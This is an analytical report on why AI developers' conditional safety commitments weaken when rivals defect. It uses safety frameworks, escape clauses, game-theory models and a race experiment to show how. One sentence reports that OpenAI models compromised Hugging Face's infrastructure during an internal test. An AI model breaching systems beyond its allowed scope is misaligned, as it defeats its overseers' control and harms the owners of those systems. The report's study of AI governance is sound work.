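# Why conditional safety commitments erode when rival AI developers defect or threaten to

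## What a conditional safety commitment is

A conditional safety commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to take a stated protective step if a stated condition occurs. Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made such promises since 2023. In a typical one, a company promises that if a model becomes able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until safeguards reliably stop people from getting that help. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse, theft or loss of control of a model. A company usually collects these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what protection each one requires.

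The promises matter most when they are hardest to keep. A company that holds back a finished model loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while its competitors may have promised nothing, or may have made the same promise and dropped it. The people who designed these commitments foresaw this problem and wrote provisions for it, and those provisions are a large part of why the commitments erode.

### The parts of a commitment

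Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the approach in 2023, gave an example in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The condition, or "tripwire", is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky had in mind a chance above about 10 percent for someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months.

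The developer promises to deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. If it can't do this, it promises not to deploy or even keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as the model nears the tripwire.

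Nobody can test that condition directly, because that would mean having novices make weapons, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't necessarily mean it is dangerous. A careful developer therefore leaves a buffer and acts when the tests suggest that the tripwire is close.

Companies vary a lot in how much they promise. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covers the twelve policies in print that December. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon and xAI had only the deployment kind, and a halt on release alone does not protect against theft of the weights or a model that misbehaves inside the company. The conditions also differ in form.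 One of xAI's required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions before the company would deploy it, while Microsoft's relied on a judgement about whether a capability was low, medium, high or critical. A numerical threshold leaves less to argue about but measures something much narrower than the danger itself.

Someone also has to decide whether the condition holds, and in these policies that person works for the developer or sits on its board. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, gave oversight to a board of four of its own officers.

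The developer's own judgment of whether its models have the listed capabilities is arguably the weakest part of a conditional safety commitment. Karnofsky began working full-time on Anthropic's policy in January 2025, and Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes enormous pressure to find that the company's models lacked those capabilities, because the opposite finding would have obliged it to slow down or stop unilaterally. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. When a model reaches a worrying score, it often makes sense to pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards, but METR (2024) warned that a developer under intense pressure has ample opportunity to design the new tests to give the answer it wants.

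The remaining part is the escape clause, which lets the developer relax the commitment in stated circumstances. This report focuses on clauses triggered by a rival developer's actions.

### Conditions about the model and conditions about rivals

A capability condition depends on what the developer's own models can do. For example, the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared called for a halt to further development at the "Critical" level of capability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet that threshold in cybersecurity. A month earlier, OpenAI models had compromised the infrastructure of the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses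 major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI acted earlier than its framework literally required, since the evidence was preliminary, but it did not fully halt development.

A rival condition makes a commitment depend on what competitors do. It can be the whole promise ("we will hold back as long as they do") or an escape clause that cancels a promise about capabilities. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper offered sample wording for such a clause, under which a developer may stop adhering to the commitment if someone who is not adhering is close to building more capable models.

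Suppose developer A adopts the weapons commitment with that clause. A's tests show that its new model can help a novice make a weapon, and its safeguards aren't ready, so A must hold the model back. A week later, A learns that developer B, which has no safety framework, is close to finishing a stronger model. The clause now allows A to release its model, even though the model is just as dangerous as before and its safeguards are no better.

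A holds back only if its model is dangerous *and* no unrestrained rival is close. These conditions are unlikely to be independent. Karnofsky expected any given capability to get cheaper and easier to produce over time, bringing in more companies, so by the time A's model is dangerous, B's may well be too. As a made-up example, suppose an unrestrained rival is close 20 percent of the time overall, but 80 percent of the time once A's model is dangerous. Someone who looked only at the first figure would expect the promise to hold in four out of five of the cases it was written for, when it would actually hold in one out of five.

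The original proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the group was still called ARC Evals, had a stricter escape clause. A developer could use it to keep scaling up its models only if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. The clause requires danger from rivals, whereas the Carnegie sample requires only that a rival be ahead. It is unclear whether any company would make the required disclosures. Karnofsky hoped in 2024 that the situation was not imminent, because the developers likely to build the next generation of top models had mostly shown interest in if-then commitments.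 OpenAI's framework has included a clause about rivals since 2025.

### Why developers adopted them

In 2023 some people thought catastrophic AI capabilities might be a year or two away, and others thought they might never come. Nobody could settle the disagreement, but neither group had to give way to support an if-then commitment, because it requires safeguards only when the danger arrives. Until then, the company spends some money on tests and little else. METR expected the idea to appeal even to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development, since the same policy would stop development if tests revealed a real danger.

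Conditional commitments also help companies plan. A developer that expects its models to reach the tripwire in two years knows how long it has to make them resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its refusals) and to secure the weights, and it can hire accordingly. Some evidence suggests this worked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credited Anthropic's policy with making its models more resistant to jailbreaks, on a narrow set of weapons-related uses, than they would otherwise have been. He said the work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky helped design the policy, which is a potential source of bias, but he also acknowledged drawbacks, such as that the policy may have drawn effort away from more ordinary security work.

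The commitments could also serve as a template for law. In Karnofsky's 2024 timeline, companies would experiment for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation would then build on whatever had proved practical. Something like this happened. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Singer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a year after the law passed, that how California implements it will matter well beyond the state. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper, since its signatories proceed with a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, by criteria they define themselves. The law has mostly adopted the duty to have a framework. Karnofsky judged in 2026 that regulation had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious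 safeguards or a pause.

Looking back, Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that the prospect of embarrassment was enough to press companies to prepare safeguards, without an ironclad promise. In 2023, METR had told readers to expect a halt in development wherever sufficiently accurate tests found dangerous capabilities that the developer could not yet handle. The two accounts can both be true, since METR's text also contained the escape clause and a warning that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Readers could still reasonably take the halt as the main point, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

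### From the first policies to Seoul

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, OpenAI followed within months, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. The idea became close to an industry norm on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, those without a safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France.

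*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below them. The text contains no rival condition, but it allows a company's approach to evolve with the science, provided the company discloses this publicly and gives reasons. A signatory could therefore add a rival condition to its own framework later and still meet the letter of that provision, as long as it publicly explained the change.

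Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, still had not published one well after the deadline.

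### Telling a failure from a revision

Safety frameworks are meant to be revised, so a revision does not by itself break a commitment. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provided for updates, and Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two. But competition can damage a commitment in three ways, each of which resembles a legitimate change.

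*Weakening* happens when a developer keeps the commitment but makes it require less, by raising the threshold, softening the response or widening the escape clause. It can be detected by applying the old and new texts to the same model and test results. If only the old text requires a protective step, whether the change is a legitimate revision depends on the reason for it. Legitimate reasons include new evidence that the capability is less dangerous, or a cheaper safeguard that works as well. For example, Magic, a company building coding models, said in advance that it might raise its threshold if public evidence emerged that models above that threshold could spread freely without significant catastrophic risk.

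A competitor's release is a different kind of reason, because it makes the promise harder to keep without making the model any less dangerous. The developer can reply that its model adds little to the risk that other developers' systems have already created. This argument from marginal risk has some merit, but a developer that relies on it has replaced its promise to keep its own model safe with a promise not to add much to the overall risk.

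Disclosure rules help with this test, though outsiders still have to judge whether a developer's reason for a change is good. Under the EU code, a developer records how and why it changed its framework. Under SB 53, it must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change.

*Preemptive abandonment* is dropping a restraint because the developer expects a rival to defect, before the rival has done so. (To defect is to break or refuse a restraint that others keep or expect everyone to keep.) When an escape clause names an act by a rival, a developer that drops its restraint after that act, and meets the clause's other terms, has followed its stated policy, even if the result is unwelcome. If the rival had not yet acted, the developer has not followed the policy. This distinction is much harder to draw when a forecast triggers the clause, such as a rival being "close" to a better model.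 An outsider can then do little more than ask which rival the developer means and what its evidence is.

A developer that changes a commitment early may be revising it on principle or abandoning it preemptively, and the date alone isn't enough to tell which. Karnofsky defended Anthropic's 2026 rewrite partly by arguing that a principled revision sends a better signal than a retreat at the last possible moment, and an early change does at least give everyone notice. A more useful question than when the change came is whether the developer would have made it if it had no competitors.

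*Unconditional escalation* is retaliation that continues or grows whatever the rival does next. Suppose A drops a safeguard because B dropped one. If A's policy provided for this, and A restores the safeguard when B does, A's response was conditional. If B restores its safeguards and A doesn't, or A removes another, A's conduct no longer depends on B, even if A still cites B as the reason. A response is conditional only if B could do something that would make A stop, and ideally A specifies in writing what that is. The early models for escape clauses, METR's and Karnofsky's, both describe when a developer may leave its commitment, but neither specifies when it must return.

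## When matching a rival's conduct keeps both restrained

Two competing developers that don't trust each other can still both hold back, provided each expects the other to match whatever it does. Game theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used (A's comes first), the game looks like this:

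| | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the 5 the temptation (T), the 3 the reward (R), the 1 the punishment (P) and the 0 the sucker's payoff (S). If B holds back, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by holding back. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by holding back. So A does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

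The units of the payoffs are arbitrary, but their order matters. A developer that expects to win an open race may prefer a race to mutual restraint, which puts its P above its R. Threatening to race won't restrain that developer, because it already prefers a race.

### The threat to end restraint for good

Now suppose the two developers play this game repeatedly. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the current one. Each developer makes the harshest possible threat, which is to permanently drop its restraint if the other defects once.

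If both hold back forever, A gets 3 every round, which is worth 3/(1−δ) in total. If A defects and B responds in the next round, A gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by (1−δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

This assumes that B notices at once. If A can defect for k rounds before B responds, A collects 5 in each of those rounds and drops to 1 only afterwards. The same algebra then gives

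δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what A gains in each round it defects without retaliation, and the denominator is how much worse A does in each round once B retaliates. δᵏ is the weight A puts, when it defects, on the round in which retaliation starts. If A is perfectly patient and discounts the future only because the race might end, the condition requires at least an even chance, when A defects, that the race will still be going when B responds.

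| Rounds before the rival responds (k) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds | Highest chance of the race ending each round, for a perfectly patient developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.94 | 6% |

The length of the lag depends on the safeguard. Everyone can see a rival release a model, but a shortened internal test or a postponed security upgrade might come out only through a leak, months later. California's 30-day disclosure rule keeps the lag short when a developer changes the text of its framework. A company that quietly does less without changing the text could go unnoticed for much longer.

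δ combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round at all. Suppose a developer values next round's payoffs at 95 percent of this round's, and the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Then δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is enough for restraint to survive a lag of two rounds but not three. If the chance of the race ending rises to 50 percent, δ falls to about 0.48 and restraint fails even when detection is immediate. And if both developers know which round is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

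This is a particular concern for AI developers, because defecting may itself decide the race. The formula assumes that B can still hurt A after discovering the defection. Suppose instead that, with probability w, one round's head start puts A permanently out of reach, and A keeps getting 5 every round. With immediate detection, the condition becomes δ(1−w) ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.76, restraint survives only if w is below about 34 percent, and if w is above 50 percent, no amount of patience is enough. A developer that expects a short head start to become a permanent lead therefore has little to fear from retaliation, however fast its rivals detect the defection.

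Even when δ is high enough, restraint is only one of the possible outcomes. If each developer expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by holding back alone, so both defect as expected. A developer may also drop its restraint because it fears its rival is about to, which the formula leaves out.

### Mistaken retaliation

Permanent retaliation is B's strongest deterrent, but once B starts, it keeps escalating no matter what A does. If B misread A's conduct, both lose 2 per round for the rest of the race. Tit-for-tat is a milder rule under which B holds back in the first round, then copies whatever A did in the previous one. It won both computer tournaments that Axelrod reported in 1980, in which strategies from different entrants played the repeated game against one another.

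Tit-for-tat is a milder threat than permanent retaliation, so it deters A only if A is more patient. A can defect once for 5, hold back in the next round while B defects (0), and then return to 3 per round. Over the two rounds A gets 5 instead of 6, but gets all of it in the first round. A gains nothing from this only if 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, which means δ must be at least two-thirds, compared with one-half under permanent retaliation.

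Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. Suppose both developers follow it and A defects once by accident. In the next round B retaliates while A, which saw B hold back, holds back too. The round after that, A retaliates against B's retaliation. They alternate, getting 5 and 0 in turn, for an average of 2.5 each. This continues until there is a second mistake, which is equally likely to bring them back to mutual restraint (3 each) or tip them into mutual defection (1 each), where they stay until a third. In the long run the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter in mutual restraint and a quarter in mutual defection:

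½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even when mistakes are arbitrarily rare. In the long run, two players using it do exactly as well as two players who toss a coin every round. The error rate affects only how long the decline takes, but that matters in a short race. If each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, two players get through 20 rounds without a mistake about two times in three.

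The average of 2.25 also depends on developers wrongly seeing a defection as often as they miss one. False alarms seem more likely than missed defections between suspicious competitors. If they are three times as common, each developer ends up holding back only a quarter of the time, and the average falls to about 1.7.

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity, meaning that a player sometimes holds back even after the rival has defected. The best-known version forgives one defection in three. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) gives a payoff formula from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 work. With a 1 percent error rate, the formula gives two strict tit-for-tat players an average of 2.25 and two forgiving players about 2.97. Under strict tit-for-tat, a mistake sets off retaliation that lasts until the next mistake, about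 50 rounds later. With forgiveness, each defection has only a two-thirds chance of provoking another, so a mistake leads to two retaliations on average.

B can forgive at most one defection in three because A gains 2 from a single defection and loses 3 from one round of punishment. If B forgives with probability q, A's expected loss is 3(1−q), which offsets the gain only if q is no more than one-third. This limit assumes that the future counts almost as much as the present. At δ = 0.76, the loss offsets the gain only if 0.76 × 3(1−q) ≥ 2, so q can be no more than about 12 percent. Developers can therefore forgive mistakes less often when the race may end soon.

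Forgiveness also seems to work best after stricter players have driven out the habitual defectors. Grim reran Nowak and Sigmund's simulation with 121 strategies, each of which became more or less common depending on how well it scored against the rest. Strategies that nearly always defected led at first. Strict tit-for-tat had effectively eliminated them by the 250th generation, and more forgiving strategies took over only after that, forgiving first 10, then 20 and finally 30 percent of defections. When Grim had strategies play only their neighbours on a grid, an even more generous one did best, forgiving two defections in three, so the best rate isn't always one in three. But the order in which the strategies succeeded suggests that forgiveness is a poor opening policy in an industry where several companies have committed to nothing.

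In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes changed a player's intended move. Where the payoffs could sustain restraint, the successful strategies were lenient, letting a first defection pass. But a developer that waits for a second defection before responding in effect adds a round to its detection lag, which raises the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.71.

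Sometimes a developer can't observe what its rival did, only results that could have several causes. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem for cartels. Each firm in their model sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may reflect either cheating or weak demand. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms compete fully for a fixed period and then return to restraint. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, but the price wars still happen because cheating would be profitable without them.

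AI developers are in a similar position, because a rival that releases a surprisingly strong model may have skipped safety tests, or it may have had better ideas or more chips. If developers behaved like Green and Porter's firms, they would sometimes suspend their restraint when nobody had violated anything, which is a drawback when the restraint protects the public. But a fixed period settles when restraint must resume, which the early models for escape clauses left open. The period can also be short. Each round of retaliation lowers a defector's payoff by 2, against a one-time gain of 2, so with immediate and certain detection and δ = 0.76, two rounds are enough to deter defection (0.76 + 0.58 is more than 1).

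### How people behaved in a simulated AI race

These results describe players who calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported how people played a game that resembles an AI race. The study recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The game had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

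A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe. For a winner that chose Unsafe in every round, the probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Within a single round, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, two Unsafe players did better than two Safe players, getting 2 points each instead of 1. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. Game theorists call this arrangement Deadlock. The dilemma appears only when the prize and the setback are counted. Over the whole game, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 points. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 61 in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

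Because the winner takes the whole prize, even a tiny lead is worth a lot. In a nine-round game in the 90 percent group, one player might always play Safe. A rival who chooses Unsafe only in the first round finishes half a step ahead and wins, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. That rival can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. So restraint that never responds to the rival's conduct is easy to exploit in this game, even when the maximum risk is very high.

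The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected participants' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't. After seeing the first results, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 for both).

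The competitor's last move did predict a participant's choice. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the competitor had done so, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This kind of matching, known as tit-for-tat, can help as well as hurt, since participants were more likely to switch to Safe when their competitor had just played Safe.

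The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. For a participant who had just played Safe and was about level with the competitor, the odds rose by about 90 percent in the paper's main analysis. They rose by only about a third (p = 0.057) in the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Some of the apparent response to the last move may therefore reflect how that pair had been playing all along.

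The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was significant (p = 0.048) only in the model that adjusted for the participant's first move. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. In simpler models that average over all situations, participants who were ahead were also slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but not significantly. The researchers hadn't planned any of these analyses in advance, and they caution against reading them as causal.

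Applying the results to companies requires even more caution. Participants saw their competitor's last move and accumulated risk on the screen after every round, so there was no detection lag and nothing to misread, whereas real developers see little of each other's safeguards. Participants were also individuals playing for a few pounds, with no board, regulator or reputation to consider. Most seriously, the setback hit only the winner. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared in an accompanying model, tit-for-tat was the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90 percent. This is because a tit-for-tat player facing an Unsafe competitor stays half a step behind throughout, loses, and so never faces the setback. A company that loses the race to a careless rival would not be spared if the rival's model caused a catastrophe.

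### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

In an older model, a disaster harms every team. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1−s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

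Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), capped at 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (n) or their hostility (e) increases, and rises as skill matters more relative to cutting corners (μ).

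If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s−Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1−e). Overtaking is the better choice once s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader must keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. A leader that knows it is only slightly ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

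The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | All know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the outcome is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, learning about their rivals makes the outcome less safe between two bitter enemies, but safer in the last row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more than skill.

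This result is consistent with the repeated game, where restraint depends on finding out quickly what the rival did, because the two involve different kinds of information. The teams in this model learn how capable their rivals are but never how careful they are, and they choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond to each other's conduct. The result gives developers a reason to be wary of revealing how close they are to one another, but it isn't an argument against verifying safeguards. The 2026 experiment doesn't test this result, because every participant saw both the competitor's progress and its conduct.

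Developers find it hard to reveal their conduct without revealing their capability when their commitments depend on how capable their models are. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it was holding back its largest training run, it gave rivals a restraint they could match, but it also told them how strong its next model was likely to be.

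## Why a developer may drop restraint before its rival does

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does best by racing while its rival holds back. The heads of some AI companies describe different preferences. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write that the exchange suggests each company wants to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. Developers with these preferences can still race, because each may drop its restraint if it fears the other is about to do so.

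### How much confidence restraint requires

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each goes after the stag only if it trusts the other to do the same. For developers A and B, the payoffs might be (A's first):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

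A wants to match B's choice but has to act before it knows what B will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1−p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p is at least two-thirds.

If A's confidence in B is 0.70, holding back is worth 2.80 to A and racing 2.70. If that confidence falls to 0.65, holding back is worth 2.60 and racing 2.65, so A races, even though B hasn't done anything and both would still be better off if both held back. A rumour of a secret training run could cause a drop of this size. So could a suspicion that B has lost confidence in A, or a threat from B to race unless it gets its way, even if B is bluffing.

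The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma. They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in nine, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

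But this relies on both governments seeing a race as extremely dangerous. In another of the paper's examples, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. If the United States cares only about its own survival, it goes ahead, even though it thinks China probably won't.

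### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asks whether suspicion could reinforce itself in this way between two rational players. Schelling (1980) illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both may prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

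In Schelling's simplest model, a small initial suspicion doesn't grow with each layer of "he thinks I think". Each player has a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through irrationality or a mistake, and both players know these chances. Fear adds nothing to the chances if both are below a threshold, but if either is above it, both players attack for certain. The threshold is 50 percent with Schelling's payoffs, and would be one-third in the stag hunt above.

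Distrust of one developer can be enough to end restraint by both. Suppose everyone believes that developer A has a 40 percent chance of racing whatever developer B does. B then races to protect itself. A can predict this, so it races too, however trustworthy B was.

Schelling modeled how fear can build up gradually between two sides that each choose how sensitive to make their attack alarms. A more sensitive alarm catches more real attacks but also gives more false alarms, and a false alarm sets off an attack. When one side makes its alarm more sensitive, the other faces more danger of an accidental attack and tends to make its own more sensitive too. Both would be better off with less sensitive alarms. Similarly, a developer that resolves to drop its restraint at the first sign that a rival is racing gives the rival a reason to drop its own just as readily.

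### How a small suspicion spreads

In Schelling's simplest model, both sides know exactly how likely the other is to attack without good reason, and a small chance of such an attack is harmless. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that even a tiny chance of meeting an aggressive rival can make a race certain if each side is also unsure how much the other dislikes racing.

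Their players are two countries that decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons, but the model can be restated for AI developers. Mutual restraint is worth 0 to each. A developer that holds back while its rival races loses d. A developer that races pays a cost c, and gains μ (mu) if its rival holds back. Only the developer knows its own c, which could include money, the danger of an accident and the objections of its staff. Everyone knows the range of possible costs and how common each is, and the highest is below d, so every developer would rather race than be the only one holding back. (Subtracting 4 from every payoff in the stag hunt gives this game with d = 4, μ = 1 and c = 2.)

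A developer whose cost is below μ races whatever its rival does. Any other developer races only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to race. If it puts that probability at q, it races when its cost is below (1−q)μ + qd.

As a made-up example, let d be 10 and μ be 0.4, and let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 8. Five percent of developers have a cost below 0.4 and always race. The reasoning then goes as follows:

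1. Every developer knows that its rival will race with a probability of at least 5 percent. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88, so developers with costs below 0.88 also race. That makes 11 percent.
2. Every developer can work this out too, so it now expects its rival to race with a probability of at least 11 percent. The cutoff rises to about 1.46, and 18 percent race.
3. Repeating the step gives 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent, and then everyone.

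The developers reason this way before any of them has acted. All of them race, even though 95 percent would have liked mutual restraint best.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is the only equilibrium whenever F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of developers with costs up to c. Under this "multiplier condition", enough developers join the race at each step to frighten the next group into joining. The share that always races can be arbitrarily small, as long as it isn't zero.

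Racing stops spreading if there is a gap in the costs. Suppose that 5 percent always race, as before, but everyone else has a cost between 4 and 8. The first cutoff is still 0.88, but no other developer's cost falls below it, so the other 95 percent can hold back. (They could still all race if they all expected it.) The danger therefore comes largely from developers that are almost willing to race, because the few aggressive developers can lead them to race, and their racing can then lead the more reluctant majority to follow.

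The spread also requires each developer to be unsure of the other's cost. In the original example, 89 percent of developers have a cost above 0.88. If everyone knows that A is one of them, B has no reason to worry that A will race out of fear. B then holds back unless it is one of the 5 percent, and A can accept that risk.

### When talk restores restraint

It isn't obvious that talking could help, since every developer wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that the simplest kind of honesty fails: if developers with low costs admit to being hawks and the rest say they are doves, a race still follows for certain. But they found a stranger arrangement that works:

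| Developer's cost of racing | What it says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Dove | Races |
| Fairly low | Hawk | Holds back against a hawk, races against a dove |
| Higher | Dove | Holds back against a dove, races against a hawk |

Developers with fairly low costs care most about matching their rival, so they call themselves hawks to learn for certain what the rival will do. This also leaves a gap among the self-described doves, which stops fear from spreading. If developers that always race are rare enough, almost all developers hold back.

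Talk makes mutual restraint likely only if developers that always race are very rare. Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that if 5 percent of developers always race, both developers hold back 44 percent of the time, both race 32 percent of the time, and only one races 24 percent of the time. If only 0.5 percent always race, mutual restraint rises to 73 percent. Without talk, mutual restraint would never occur in either case.

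Talk can't expose the most aggressive developers, because they also claim to favor restraint. Baliga and Sjöström's example of such deception is Hitler, who signed a naval accord in 1935 limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of Britain's and did not intend to respect it. Hassabis's and Amodei's statements in January 2026 are therefore only weak evidence of what their companies would do, since a company that planned to race would have had reason to say the same.

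### How well the model fits AI companies

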